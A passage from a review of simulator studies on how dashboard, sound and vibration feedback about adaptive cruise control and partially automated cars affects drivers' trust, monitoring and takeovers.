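In the rain drives, the display had no significant effect on how drivers responded to radar failures, partly because many drivers had already switched the ACC off. The second row of the table shows 33 takeovers, nearly all in rain that was still light and split almost equally between the two groups. Drivers in the rain made only 46 braking responses to failures in total, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

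The simulated weather was also extreme, with visibility as low as 10 metres. A car followed at 20 metres per second with a headway of 1.5 seconds is 30 metres ahead, so drivers could not have seen it in the thickest fog. Most people would doubt their cruise control in those conditions even without a special display.

Still, the table lists 32 late takeovers in the two rain groups, 18 without the display and 14 with it. Some drivers clearly relied on ACC when they shouldn't have, and the display did little to help them.

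The display's design may explain why. When the radar lost the car ahead, the shape froze. But the shape also barely moves when the ACC is working well, because the ACC keeps the gap steady. A driver would have to notice that the shape was a little too still in the few seconds before it jumped. Norman's first officer had the same difficulty noticing a problem, because the captain rarely answered anyway.

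The fading colour did not help, because it followed the intensity of the rain rather than the state of the radar. Seppelt and Lee concluded that it masked the faltering movement, the one real sign of a failure. They suggest drawing the shape with coarser pixels as the information becomes less reliable.

Another remedy would be to remove the shape when the radar loses its target and name the radar as the cause. This would add a discrete warning to the continuous display. The system would also have to distinguish a lost signal from a car that has left the lane, which a radar blocked by rain may be unable to do.

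The result therefore doesn't settle which kind of interface is better when the radar signal is lost. Supporters of continuous feedback predicted an advantage for displays that make the loss obvious, and this display didn't make it obvious.

### Answering questions while driving

The main objection to continuous displays is that they take attention away from the road. To measure spare attention, Seppelt and Lee had drivers listen to six spoken messages in every drive, each describing the cost, quality and waiting time at three restaurants. Drivers then answered six questions about each message by naming a restaurant.

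Drivers with the display answered faster. In the rain they took 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for drivers without it (p = .033). In traffic the averages were 3.2 and 4.5 seconds, a difference just short of significance (p = .059). The faster group was no less accurate, as both groups got about 71 percent of the answers right. The advantage did not depend on whether drivers had ACC or controlled the speed themselves.

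Supporters of display-by-exception would expect the opposite. A likely explanation is that judging a gap through the windscreen takes effort, especially when money depends on it, and the shape reduced that effort.

Seppelt and Lee chose a second task that involved listening and speaking so that it would not interfere with looking at the display. The task therefore couldn't show whether the display competed with other demands on the driver's eyes, and none of their measures recorded where drivers looked. A driver could have answered the restaurant questions well while looking away from the road too often. If the second task had been reading a map or a phone, the display might have made things worse.

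They also checked whether drivers were sacrificing braking performance to answer faster, and found no correlation between the two reaction times. But with about 20 to 28 data points in each comparison, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to be significant, so the check could have missed a moderate trade-off.

### A display compared with nothing

In the 2007 paper's experiment, drivers in traffic responded better with the display than with no information about the ACC. No driver received a warning, so the experiment did not test the suggestion that closes the abstract, "Informing drivers may be more effective than warning drivers." A simple buzzer might also have improved drivers' responses.

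Seppelt and Lee used a blank dashboard as their baseline. They considered it a fair substitute for the ACC icons in production cars of the time, which mostly showed the set speed and the chosen gap, because neither would have changed during the experiment.

A warning might have done well under these conditions. An alarm that sounded whenever the ACC reached 0.28 g would have come early in each traffic failure, and with a failure every 16 seconds, most alarms would have signaled a real one. Drivers would not have needed an explanation of the alarm, since they could see the brake lights ahead. It is unclear, though, whether the alarm would have kept headways as steady as the display did.

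### Continuous feedback against warnings

Seppelt continued the work in a dissertation that Lee supervised. *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009) aimed to use a quantitative model to work out how a driver's understanding of ACC leads to failures in using it, and to predict how drivers would respond to feedback. It also aimed to set out a systematic way to decide what feedback drivers need when they have several things to do at once, and to assess the benefits and drawbacks of continuous feedback through both vision and sound.

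Ten years later, Seppelt and Lee (2019) published the comparison with warnings in a journal article, *Keeping the driver in the loop*, which describes two experiments with 48 drivers in a fixed-base simulator. The first compared ACC with discrete warnings to ACC with continuous information about its state relative to its operating limits. The second compared visual, auditory and combined displays of that continuous information.

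Drivers with continuous feedback relied on ACC more appropriately than drivers with discrete warnings. They more often acted before the automation failed, and they understood the system better. In the second experiment, the combined display performed best.

The abstracts of the paper and the dissertation give only the direction of such findings, without effect sizes or p-values. These omissions matter because the 2007 experiment also seemed to favour proactive intervention, and that result rested on nine takeovers against two.

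Even so, the 2019 comparison is the most direct evidence for the argument that an alarm alone doesn't show drivers what triggered it. It included the warning condition that the earlier experiment lacked, and it measured drivers' understanding, which the earlier experiment did not. An alarm that sounded sooner might also make drivers brake sooner, but they would probably learn much less about the system from it than from a continuous display.

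One of the three benefits, the increase in proactive interventions, is partly due to what continuous feedback was compared with. If a warning comes on only at the limit, drivers who depend on it have only the road itself to prompt them to act earlier, so continuous feedback would be expected to produce more proactive interventions. Seppelt and Lee describe their warnings only as discrete, so it is unclear whether any came on before the limit or indicated a cause.

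The experiment also tested the two interfaces as alternatives, but a carmaker that added a moving shape to the dashboard would be unlikely to remove the alarm. It needs to know whether the shape still helps drivers who already have a good warning, and finding out would require a group of drivers with both.

The 2019 paper's claims are more qualified than its slogan that cars should "inform instead of alert". Its highlights attribute the benefits to continuous feedback designed with its visual and cognitive demands in mind. Seppelt and Lee say these demands depend on which sense the display uses and how complex it is. A badly designed continuous display could well do worse than a warning. One example is the colour that faded in the rain in the 2007 experiment.

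The combined display's success is plausible because a sound can reach a driver who is looking at a mirror or a passenger, and a picture can then show how fast the gap is closing, which would be hard to convey precisely in sound. However, the experiment compared only continuous displays, so it does not show that a continuous display using sound and vision is better than a discrete warning that uses both.

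The sample of forty-eight drivers was larger than in 2007 but still modest. They were spread over two experiments and several interfaces, so the groups cannot have been large unless each driver tried more than one interface. With small groups, repeating the experiment could easily change the ranking of three similar displays.

### One laboratory and one kind of automation

Seppelt and Lee, who was Seppelt's doctoral adviser, ran both studies. Nissan and a US Department of Transportation fellowship funded the 2007 experiment. Erwin Boer, who coordinated the project, had co-written the 2003 proposal to match ACC's limits to drivers' habits and later sat on Seppelt's dissertation committee. None of this is improper or unusual, but people who spend years designing a display get very good at setting it up so that it works, and they tend to choose tests that suit it. A replication by researchers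 with no stake in the display would be more informative than a third study by the same team.

The 2007 display was designed for ACC with a single braking limit and a radar that could lose the car ahead. Its three quantities all describe the relation between two cars in one lane, which is nearly everything a driver supervising ACC has to judge. A system that also steers can be limited by faded lane markings, sharp bends and roadworks, and a shape based on headway and closing speed would not show any of these limits.

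With ACC alone, drivers still have to steer, so they look at the road almost all the time and will often see a car braking ahead whatever the dashboard shows. If the car steers as well, they can look away for longer. Information about how well the automation is working is then more valuable, but drivers are less likely to notice a silent display. *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Shull and colleagues, 2019) used a simulated car of this kind to compare discrete, continuous visual, and continuous visual and auditory feedback on how well the automation was keeping its lane.

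## Simulator tests of status, uncertainty and limit displays in more automated cars

Researchers testing displays in cars that steer as well as control speed measure some combination of three outcomes: whether drivers know the system's limits, whether they watch the road, and whether they take over well. In Seppelt and Lee's 2019 comparison of displays for adaptive cruise control (ACC), better knowledge and earlier action seemed to go together. When the car also steers, a display often improves one outcome with little change in the others.

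### A confidence bar and a chime

In the 2019 Iowa experiment by Gaspar and colleagues, the automation drove along a simulated interstate at 65 mph (105 km/h). When it failed, it lost the lane lines and drifted onto the shoulder. Sixty drivers aged 25 to 40 spent most of the 40-minute drive answering trivia questions on a tablet, with a $15 bonus promised for a high score. The researchers placed their work within Levels 2 and 3. The trivia task fits Level 3 better, because playing trivia would breach the driver's duties at Level 2. However, the system sometimes failed without notice, which a Level 3 system should not do.

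One group had only a discrete warning. When the car was already leaving its lane, a green road icon changed to a red steering wheel and a sound played. Another group also had a bar showing the automation's confidence in its lane keeping. Five seconds before the request to take over, the bar shrank and turned yellow, and one lane line disappeared from the icon. The remaining drivers had the same bar, plus a chime when it turned yellow.

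Drivers with the bar looked up from the tablet sooner after the request than drivers with the warning alone, both with the chime (p < .001) and without it (p = .018). Drivers with the bar and chime also took over faster than those with the warning alone (p = .009) and those with the silent bar (p = .003), but the researchers report no significant advantage in takeover time for the silent bar over the warning alone. The time drivers took to start steering did not differ significantly, though it tended to be shortest with the warning alone.

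The bar was always on the screen, but it had only three levels and stayed full until the lane lines began to disappear. In practice it gave drivers five seconds' notice, or about 145 metres at that speed, while drivers with the discrete warning had none. Takeovers improved only when a chime announced the change. This result supports an early warning with sound at least as much as it supports continuous feedback. A fourth group with the chime but no bar would have helped to separate the two effects.

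Drivers who had only the warning reported more trust and comfort than the groups with a bar. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that the bar groups' lower trust may have been better calibrated, since the system was imperfect. It may also reflect four false alarms that only those groups experienced, in which the bar turned yellow for five seconds and then recovered.

Twice during the drive, the car drifted out of its lane with no change to any display. For drivers who had the bar, it stayed full and green, which is worse than no information for anyone who had learned to rely on it. Only one of the 60 drivers recovered the car in time on both occasions. In 63 of the 120 silent failures, the driver looked up only after the car had jerked itself back into the lane. Drivers later rated how likely they would have been to take over without an alert, and their average rating was near the middle of the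 scale.

### How uncertainty displays work

The Iowa bar is an uncertainty display. The system estimates how likely it is to cope with the current situation, presents the estimate in a form the driver can see, hear or feel, and updates it as conditions change. Designers hope that when the estimate worsens, drivers will trust the automation less, watch the road more, and be better prepared if they have to take over.

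The ACC shape showed how close the car was to particular limits. An uncertainty display can instead combine fog, faded markings and a confusing junction into one quantity, which suits a car with many limits. Its weakness, which a bare alarm shares, is that the driver learns that something is wrong but not what.

*Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019) builds on two experiments from 2013. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers of a partially automated car a face with an uncertain expression and hand gestures when the automation was uncertain. Drivers with this display were more likely to recognise that the automation could fail, and had a longer time to collision when they took over. Because the face was either shown or not, it was closer to an early warning than to continuous feedback. Helldin and colleagues displayed several levels of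 uncertainty while a car drove itself through snow. Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018) note in *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* that these drivers switched to manual control faster than drivers without the display.

In his own first experiment, Kunze simulated a Level 3 car on a motorway in changing fog. Thirty-four drivers worked on a visual search task on a tablet. For half of them, the instrument panel also showed a stylised heartbeat, which ran at 50 beats per minute in clear air and rose to 140 in the thickest fog. The panel flashed red whenever the rate went up. Near the end of the 20-minute drive, the automation switched off when the car was seven seconds from a stopped car, while another car was overtaking on the right.

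Kunze's drivers faced a single failure, which is far closer to ordinary driving than the dozens possible in Seppelt and Lee's 2007 experiment. However, Kunze's drivers had practised a takeover beforehand.

Among drivers with the heartbeat display, the average trust rating fell from 77 percent in the clearest conditions to 43 percent when visibility dropped to about 400 metres. Drivers without the display saw the same fog, but their trust did not vary with it. Drivers with the display also looked at the road more as the fog thickened. When Kunze froze the simulation and asked about the surrounding traffic, 15 of 17 drivers with the display correctly said whether other vehicles were near, compared with 10 of 17 without it.

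Their takeovers were safer by one measure, the shortest time to collision, which averaged 2.8 seconds with the heartbeat and 1.6 seconds without it (p = .032). They did not respond significantly faster, and they swerved about as hard. At the thickest setting, drivers could see only 91 metres, or about three seconds, ahead, so they probably couldn't have spotted the stopped car before the request came. The advantage more likely came from already knowing which lane they were in and that a car was passing.

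The heartbeat also took effort to use. Drivers with it rated their effort at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for the others, and completed fewer search tasks even in clear air. In the 40 seconds before the failure, they spent nearly five seconds looking at the heartbeat. Kunze then built a display that drivers could read without looking directly at it. In a later simulator study, it required fewer glances and less effort than the heartbeat, and the benefits for trust and driving remained.

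In Kunze's simulator, the heartbeat display matched the fog exactly, but a real car has to estimate its own reliability. If that estimate is wrong, the automation can fail without warning, as it did in Iowa.

Drivers may also misread a correct estimate. Faltaous and colleagues had 20 people use a car between Levels 2 and 3. A strip of lights above a tablet ran from red for low reliability to green for high. During parts of the drive, the car handled 70 percent of encounters correctly whatever the colour. Most people noticed no difference in its performance but said they trusted it more when the lights were reddish, the opposite of what the designers intended. Every participant still wanted cars to provide this kind of information.

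### Lights that point towards the hazard

Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016), in *Supporting the changing driver's task*, tested displays in a simulated, partially automated traffic-jam system that steered and kept its distance at up to 50 km/h. Thirty-seven drivers tried three interfaces and had a tablet for news and music. The simplest interface gave only sounds, one for "pay attention" and another for "take over". The next added icons and text behind the steering wheel. The most elaborate combined the same sounds with coloured lights. Blue light around the wheel meant that the automation was working, yellow light at the edge of the windscreen showed the direction of a possible hazard, and red light with a vibrating seat meant that the driver had to take over immediately.

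When another vehicle merged and the alert had no sound, drivers noticed the yellow light in 19 of 23 cases and the icon in 9 of 22 (p = .004). At a busy junction, they also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly with the lights than with the icons, though that result relies on a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach.

None of this led to better emergency responses. Drivers crashed in 10 of 49 emergencies with the lights and vibration, 7 of 48 with sound alone and 6 of 47 with the icons, and rankings of how well they avoided accidents did not differ significantly among the three interfaces. The researchers suspect that the combined red light, noise and vibration startled people. Twenty-one drivers disliked some aspect of how this interface attracted their attention, but it was the most popular of the three.

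With only 48 emergencies for each interface, the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. It would have needed roughly 280 for each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 15 to 7.5 percent.

In a less urgent event, the car ahead left the lane, so the system had nothing to follow and handed back control. Drivers took over successfully in 39 percent of cases with sound alone and in about 55 percent with either visual display. But those who responded were quickest with sound alone, averaging 4.3 seconds, compared with 4.9 with the icons and 5.3 with the lights. Neither the success rates nor the response times differed significantly, though both patterns would be expected if extra information helps people work out what to do but takes time to interpret.

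### Naming the limit and its cause

An interface can show which limit is approaching, information that an uncertainty bar does not give. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, showed half of their 40 drivers a cloud on the instrument panel of a simulated Level 2 car. The cloud was yellow and medium-sized when the car was getting closer to a limit, then large and red when the car was about to reach it. A message gave the cause and the remedy, such as "Sharp bend, reduce speed to 85 km/h". These drivers also heard tones and felt the steering wheel vibrate when the automation handed back control. The other half had an ordinary panel showing which functions were on.

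The drivers, aged 39 to 65, came once a week for three weeks. In the first and last drives, they met 20 events in 30 minutes, made up of bends, traffic jams, worn lane markings and patches of fog. Four of the events exceeded the automation's limits. Everyone had first read a tutorial that described all four situations and what to do in them.

The limits display improved knowledge on two of twelve questions. Drivers with the display scored 6.2 out of 10 for accuracy on whether the automation could handle any bend, compared with 4.3 for the others (p = .029). They scored 3.8 on whether ACC could always brake enough to match the car ahead, compared with 2.0 for the others (p = .032). Even the drivers with the display leaned towards the wrong answer on this second question, although they had been given a tutorial and the display was designed to point out this basic ACC limit.

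Drivers with the display had better knowledge of how the system behaved in bends and traffic jams, but they did not steer better in bends or keep longer headways. They drove better than the others only in fog, where they strayed about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane after the automation stopped steering, compared with 0.43 metres for the others (p = .007). Their knowledge of how the system behaved in fog was no better.

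The display also increased workload, and trust rose more among the drivers who had it. Monsaingeon and colleagues regard the extra trust as reassuring, but that view is hard to accept fully because these drivers' performance had hardly changed. In Kunze's experiment, trust fell when conditions grew worse, which is closer to calibration than a general rise is.

### Boxes around what the car has detected

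Another approach is to show the driver what the car's cameras have recognised. In *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (2021), Yang, Inoue and colleagues projected the forward view onto a head-up display and drew a box around every object a simulated Level 2 car had identified. The software recognised cars, buses and trucks but was designed not to recognise motorcycles or traffic pylons, so these appeared without boxes.

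Eighteen drivers aged 20 to 25 took part, some with the boxes and some without. Each passed several unrecognised pylons and motorcycles in the neighbouring lane, where they posed no danger. In one emergency, the car ahead then changed lanes and revealed pylons in the driver's path. In another, a car pulled out from a side road.

By the end, the two groups differed on six of twelve questions about what the system could recognise and handle, including those about motorcycles. They did not differ significantly in how quickly they intervened in either emergency (p = .56 and p = .64), though the sample was so small that only a large difference would have shown. Some drivers said afterwards that they had been looking at the head-up display when the hazard appeared, which suggests one reason the boxes might not help.

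The remaining six questions were about trust and attention, such as whether it was acceptable to look away from the traffic or use a phone while the system was on. The groups gave similar answers. Drivers had learned that the car could not detect a motorcycle, but they did not conclude that they should watch more carefully than anyone else.

Drivers can also easily overlook a motorcycle's missing box. They have to see the motorcycle, check the display and notice that the box is not there, much as drivers in the ACC experiment had to notice that a shape had stopped moving. A display that marked objects the car was unsure about would be easier to read, but the car cannot mark an object it has not detected.

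Sharma, Yasuda and Kuehner (2023), in *Continuous Visual Feedback of Risk for Haptic Lateral Assistance*, set out to extend Seppelt and Lee's findings to steering. Fifteen people held a wheel that turned by itself in a tabletop simulation of a Level 2 car. They tried it with and without a head-up display that coloured the areas beside the car yellow and red as the risk increased. Ratings of usefulness (p = .29) and satisfaction (p = 1.00) did not differ significantly. People did think the display would help in critical situations, and some wanted it to appear only then, as supporters of display-by-exception would predict. The sessions lasted two and a half minutes and did not test takeovers, so the results concern first impressions.

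### Production displays and training

The displays so far were prototypes, but Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) used a Mercedes's own instrument panel in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*. They showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of the 2017 car, with the panel in view, to test whether people could tell what the ACC and lane centring were doing and whether training would help.

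Training helped people notice notifications about lane centring but not about ACC, and it only moderately improved their understanding of the system's limits. People recognised the system's status better when they used the right part of the display, so the information can help those who know where to look. Watching a video is easier than driving because there is nothing else to do, so people who had trouble reading the panel in the video would probably have trouble on a motorway too.

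Better training material may not be enough either. *Driver Training for Automated Vehicle Technology* compared 40 volunteers who either read the owner's manual or used multimedia training built around the car's own displays. The two groups differed little in knowledge and not at all in behaviour or attitudes. Time spent using the automation strongly influenced people's behaviour and attitudes, but not their knowledge of the system.

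### What drivers learn from failures alone

Drivers might learn things from failures that they cannot learn from a display, if experience changes behaviour more than instruction does. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tested this in *How Can I Trust You?*, a simulator study of a Level 3 car. They told their 40 participants nothing about the system's limits. Drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet during three motorway drives of about 15 minutes each, and rated their trust eight times in each drive.

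The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told drivers that half of their payment depended on how the drive went. Drivers trusted the automation less in the second drive, watched the road more and took over more often. Kunze's drivers who had no heartbeat display did not adjust their trust to fog, but their car's behaviour gave no sign that the fog mattered, whereas Ebinger's drivers could see the car swerve and had money at stake.

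During the third drive, the automation failed twice, either early or late, by swerving into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell immediately and later recovered fully. Monitoring rose as soon as a failure began and dropped as soon as it ended, although the researchers had expected it to decline slowly. Whether the failures came early or late made no difference to trust.

Ebinger and colleagues had good reason to expect a slower return, because Seppelt and Lee found a lag in drivers' use of ACC in 2007. But the failures in that experiment came with rain or heavy traffic, which gave drivers a reason to expect more failures. After a swerve with no visible cause, drivers don't know what to watch for.

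A cautious driver's trust would not have recovered fully, even though the car was driving well again. The car had left its lane twice, nobody had explained why, and the drive had at most about 11 minutes left after the second failure. The researchers conclude that drivers would benefit from help in recalibrating their trust after a failure. An explanation could help, for example by telling the driver that worn markings caused the swerve and that the next ten kilometres have the same markings.

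### Why knowing a limit may not improve a takeover

Five of these experiments compared displays and measured how drivers took over. In the two that also tested drivers' knowledge, differences in knowledge between displays did not match differences in takeovers.

| Display and year | Automation | Knowing the limits | Watching | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icons, or lights with vibration (2016) | Level 2 | Not tested by questionnaire | Drivers noticed lights more often than icons | No significant difference |
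| Confidence bar (2019) | Levels 2 to 3 | Not tested | Drivers looked up sooner | Faster only with a chime |
| Heartbeat (2019) | Level 3 | Not tested | Drivers watched the road more in fog | More time to spare, but no faster |
| Boxes around detected objects (2021) | Level 2 | Better on half the questions | Not measured | No significant difference |
| Cloud with named limits, tones and vibration (2023) | Level 2 | Better for bends and traffic jams | Drivers looked at the panel more before bends and worn markings | Steadier in fog only |

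Drivers answering a questionnaire read a description of a situation and predict what the automation will do. On the road, they have to recognise the situation themselves, often within a second or two and while thinking about something else. Knowing that the car ignores pylons doesn't help a driver until they see the pylons, and by then an uninformed driver can see them too.

Drivers also need time to read information shown as text. In Monsaingeon and colleagues' experiment, the limits display appeared for about 20 seconds before a sharp bend and 8 seconds before a traffic jam, the two situations in which drivers' knowledge improved. It appeared for only 3 seconds before fog and missing markings. The researchers suggest that drivers read the message and learned from it when they had time. In fog, they may instead have noticed the coloured cloud in their peripheral vision and reacted without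 learning anything. This would explain why knowledge and driving improved in different situations, though the tones and vibrating wheel could also explain the better steering in fog.

Drivers get better with practice at steering a car that has just stopped steering itself. Where the lane markings were missing, drivers in both of Monsaingeon's groups strayed 1.42 metres from the centre of the lane in the first drive and 1.07 metres in the last (p = .003). The display did not affect this improvement.

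Drivers who look at the road sooner do not always take over sooner. In half of the Iowa takeovers that came with a request, the tablet went blank 0.3 seconds before the request. Drivers then looked up sooner but took longer to take over (p = .003). But in a later dissertation, *Maintaining attention with enhanced human-machine interfaces in conditionally automated driving* (2023), Shull, who worked on that experiment, reports that removing the other task sped up both the look and the takeover. In the same dissertation, the confidence display with a chime sped up only the look back to the road, so the faster takeovers found in 2019 may not be a dependable effect.

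Some of the null results have a less discouraging explanation. In several of the experiments, every driver received a signal when it was time to take over, and a driver can respond to a loud noise and a red light without knowing what caused them. Understanding should matter more when no signal comes, or well before one is due. A driver who knows that the automated steering fails where lane markings are worn can take the wheel when the road surface deteriorates, and so avoid the emergency that an experiment would measure.

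Most of the experiments gave drivers little room to intervene proactively. Van den Beukel and colleagues advised drivers to intervene only when it seemed necessary to avoid an accident. Monsaingeon and colleagues told them to use the automation as much as possible and to switch it back on as soon as they could. Kunze's software did not allow drivers to take over before the request. By contrast, Seppelt and Lee's 2007 study let drivers choose when to use ACC, so they had room to intervene proactively.

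Drivers in Iowa could take over early, and did so on 25 of about 360 occasions. But they also had a trivia score to maintain and at most five seconds' notice. No driver in these experiments had both a display of approaching limits and a free choice about when to stop relying on the car, so the ACC result is still largely untested in cars that also steer.

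## Experiments on sound, vibration and combined signals

The chime that accompanied the Iowa confidence bar probably mattered because a visual display helps drivers only when they look at it. Drivers can notice sound and touch signals without looking, but these signals have other limitations.

### What each channel can carry

Visual displays convey the most detail. One picture can show which car the radar is tracking, how fast the gap is closing and how near the ACC is to its braking limit, and it stays on the screen so the driver can check it again. But drivers have to take their eyes off the road to read it, and they will miss it if they are looking at a phone or a mirror.

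Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking. It can vary in pitch and loudness or come from one side of the car, though people cannot locate a sound precisely. Speech can convey the cause of a problem, but a message such as "Radar blocked by rain" takes more than a second to say, and the driver cannot go back and check it.

A vibrating seat or a turning steering wheel also reaches a driver who is looking away, and loud music does not drown it out. Some touch signals suggest what to do. A brief pulse of the brakes draws attention to braking, as Lee and colleagues point out, whereas a tone has no natural connection with the brake pedal. However, drivers must be in contact with whatever delivers the signal, and they have to learn what most vibration patterns mean.

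Redundancy means sending the same message through two or more channels at once. If a driver missed 40 percent of icons and 5 percent of tones, and the misses were independent, the driver would miss both 2 percent of the time. Designers can also use the channels for different purposes, such as a tone to make the driver look up and a picture to show why. The AAA Foundation's *Human Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, a literature review from a US road-safety charity, recommends this second approach, with visual displays for continuous status and detail, and sound or touch to redirect attention in critical situations.

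### Sixty distracted drivers

The 2008 ACC study by Lee and colleagues compared sound and touch directly. It used the National Advanced Driving Simulator in Iowa, which has a moving platform, so drivers could feel the car brake. Forty-eight of the 60 drivers had ACC. Their warning combined an icon of two cars colliding with a tone, a seat vibration, a brake pulse or all three. The other 12 controlled their own speed and received the icon and tone.

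A recorded voice asked drivers 62 times in 35 minutes to press a button and count how often the digit 4 appeared in a rapid series of numbers. Pressing the button also triggered the traffic events, so each event began just as the driver turned to the task. In one of the two severe events, the car ahead braked at 0.7 g. In the other, it changed lanes and revealed a vehicle about 93 metres ahead travelling at 32 km/h, while the driver was travelling at 105 km/h.

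Drivers with the icon and tone braked soonest after the warning, whether or not they had ACC. Drivers who received all the signals together took over 0.4 seconds longer to brake (p < .05), which is about 12 metres of travel at that speed. Adding only the seat vibration or only the brake pulse to the icon did not make drivers reliably slower than those without ACC. The delay in braking seems to have done little harm, because the hardest braking and the shortest time to collision were similar in every group. Four crashes occurred in 120 severe events, and they were not concentrated in any group.

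Across the groups, drivers pressed the brake 1.23 seconds after the warning when the car ahead braked, and 0.58 seconds after it when a slow vehicle came into view. The warning came later in the second event, 1.7 seconds after the start rather than 0.7. Measured from the start of the event, drivers took longer to brake for the slow vehicle, about 2.3 seconds compared with 1.9. Many had probably begun to react to it before they heard or felt the warning.

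The brake pulse had one small advantage over the tone. In moderate stops, the shortest time to collision averaged 5.88 seconds with the pulse and 5.57 seconds with the tone. But the ACC would have kept it at about 5.5 seconds if the driver had done nothing, so the driver didn't need to intervene in these stops.

Each driver also received one false warning. Seventy-eight percent moved a foot to the brake pedal or held it there, and 57 percent pressed it. The type of signal made no significant difference, so the study provides no evidence that touch signals cause more needless braking. But one false warning per driver is weak evidence, especially of how people would respond after a month of them.

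The results include no test of whether drivers understood the warnings. Drivers hardly needed to understand them in these events, because they had practised with the warning minutes earlier and could see the cause through the windscreen. Lee and colleagues distinguish such cases from sensor failures, for which cars typically gave no alert. In a 1998 experiment they cite, more than a quarter of drivers failed to intervene when a sensor failure made the ACC accelerate into the car ahead.

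These drivers could also feel the ACC begin braking roughly 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the alert, although this braking was not designed as a warning. The researchers think it may have helped bring drivers back to the task, and that simulators without motion may exaggerate how hard it is to take over. Seppelt and Lee's simulators did not move, so part of their display's benefit may have come from replacing information that drivers feel through the seat in a real car.

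### Why adding signals can slow drivers down

The slow response to the full set of signals is surprising, because people in laboratory tasks usually react faster to a light, a sound and a touch together than to any one of them. However, Lee and colleagues cite a similar delay with a lane-departure warning in 1996, and a 2001 study of patient monitoring in which people did worse with sound and vision together than with either alone.

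They suggest that combining signals helps when people perceive them as one event and hinders when they perceive several. Their own signals were poorly matched. The brake pulse ended after 0.4 seconds, while the vibration was still moving along the seat, and the tone lasted 2.1 seconds, so a driver could reasonably have wondered whether this was one event or three. Signals that started, peaked and stopped together might have worked better, but the experiment did not test them. The combination may also have startled drivers, as van den Beukel and colleagues suspected when their own combination of red light, noise and vibration failed to reduce crashes.

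Results differ for takeover requests in more automated cars. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment in which combining sight, sound and vibration produced the best takeovers and a visual request alone produced the worst. A driver who has been reading for ten minutes may need several signals. The drivers in the 2008 study were less absorbed than their task suggests, since they kept their eyes on the road for about 68 percent of the three seconds after pressing the button. An icon and a tone may already have been enough for them, in which case extra signals would mainly have added confusion.

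In a 2013 experiment that Pandey cites, people judged warnings that used more channels to be more urgent and, to a lesser extent, more annoying. The added urgency justifies the annoyance when a crash is imminent, but not for a message that the driver can safely read a minute later.

### Owners who acted before the alert

Drivers experienced with ACC often respond before a warning sounds. NHTSA's 2015 simulator study tested 24 people who already used ACC in their own cars. It included 96 events that were meant to trigger an audible alert to brake, but only 17 did. Most drivers had switched off the ACC after the other car began to brake or cut in but before the alert was due. In nine of the 17 cases, the driver was already responding when the alert sounded.

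The alert was thus mainly a backup. It failed twice, both times with the same driver, who had said in a questionnaire that ACC would not warn a driver who got too close. One driver is too few to tell whether this mistaken belief caused the missed responses. Still, a driver who does not expect a warning sound from the ACC could easily mistake it for a message about something else.

The owners' complaints are also relevant to the choice of channel. Three found the ACC icon hard to see because of its position or brightness, which matters if the icon is the only sign that the system is on. Three others disliked getting no warning when the car ahead slowed down gradually.

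### Continuous sound in a truck cab

A continuous sound could let drivers notice a gradual change without looking at a display. In *Continuous auditory feedback on the status of adaptive cruise control, lane deviation*, Bazilinskyy, Larsson and colleagues (2019) tested this in a Volvo truck on a Swedish motorway. They expected drivers to find it more natural than beeps, because truck drivers already listen to the engine and wind. Twenty-three Volvo employees with truck licences took part.

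The researchers designed three sounds to blend into the noise of the cab:

- A hiss like wind played whenever ACC was on, and its pitch rose with speed.
- A low hum like a rumble strip grew stronger on the side towards which the truck was drifting.
- A second wind-like noise began when time headway fell below 3.5 seconds and grew louder as the gap closed.

Drivers tried the ACC sound alone, the lane and headway sounds on another stretch, and finally all three. They understood the sounds easily but did not want them. On a satisfaction scale from −2 to +2, the ACC sound averaged −0.76, the lane sound −0.28, the headway sound −0.08 and the full set −0.49 (p = .020 for the difference). One driver compared the ACC sound to a "malfunctioning fan". Several wanted the reverse, with silence while ACC was on and a sound when it was off.

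Drivers commented most favourably on the lane sound. Some thought it would help novices, and one preferred it to the truck's standard lane warning because it offered support without implying a lack of ability. The headway sound was hard to hear, partly because short gaps were rare on the route. Blending sounds into the wind noise also conflicts with their purpose, since drivers get no information from a sound they can't distinguish from the wind.

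This result does not necessarily conflict with Seppelt and Lee's 2019 experiment, in which a continuous display combining sound and vision worked best, because Bazilinskyy and colleagues measured acceptance rather than driving performance. People can drive better with a sound they dislike, at least for the length of an experiment.

The sounds also carried different information. A change in Seppelt and Lee's feedback could mean that the ACC was nearing a limit, whereas the truck's ACC sound indicated only that the system was on and, through its pitch, the truck's speed, which the speedometer already showed. It would have sounded the same whether the ACC was well within its limits or braking as hard as it could, so although it played constantly, it was hardly continuous feedback on the automation's performance. The headway sound was closer to Seppelt and Lee's idea, and drivers disliked it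 less, although they may simply have heard less of it.

The study also does not show that drivers prefer discrete warnings. Of the 13 people who commented on the truck's standard alerts, nine said the lane warning was annoying or needed improvement. Those alerts were not rated on the same satisfaction scale, so the two approaches cannot be ranked. The participants were also not typical long-haul drivers, as 13 of the 23 had driven a truck no more than 1,000 km in the past year. Someone who spends all day in a cab might get used to the sound or come to hate it.

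Annoyance matters for safety because a driver who finds a system irritating may switch it off. It also influences what carmakers build. In the Volvo XC90, a green icon silently turns grey when the automation can no longer detect its surroundings clearly. Bazilinskyy and colleagues think the change is probably silent because frequent sounds annoy people. This spares drivers many trivial beeps, but a driver who is looking elsewhere may miss the change.

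### Guidance through the steering wheel

Steering-wheel torque is a quieter form of continuous feedback. A motor gently turns the wheel to guide the car towards the centre of the lane, and the driver can feel the direction and strength of the correction. The driver still steers and can follow or resist the correction.

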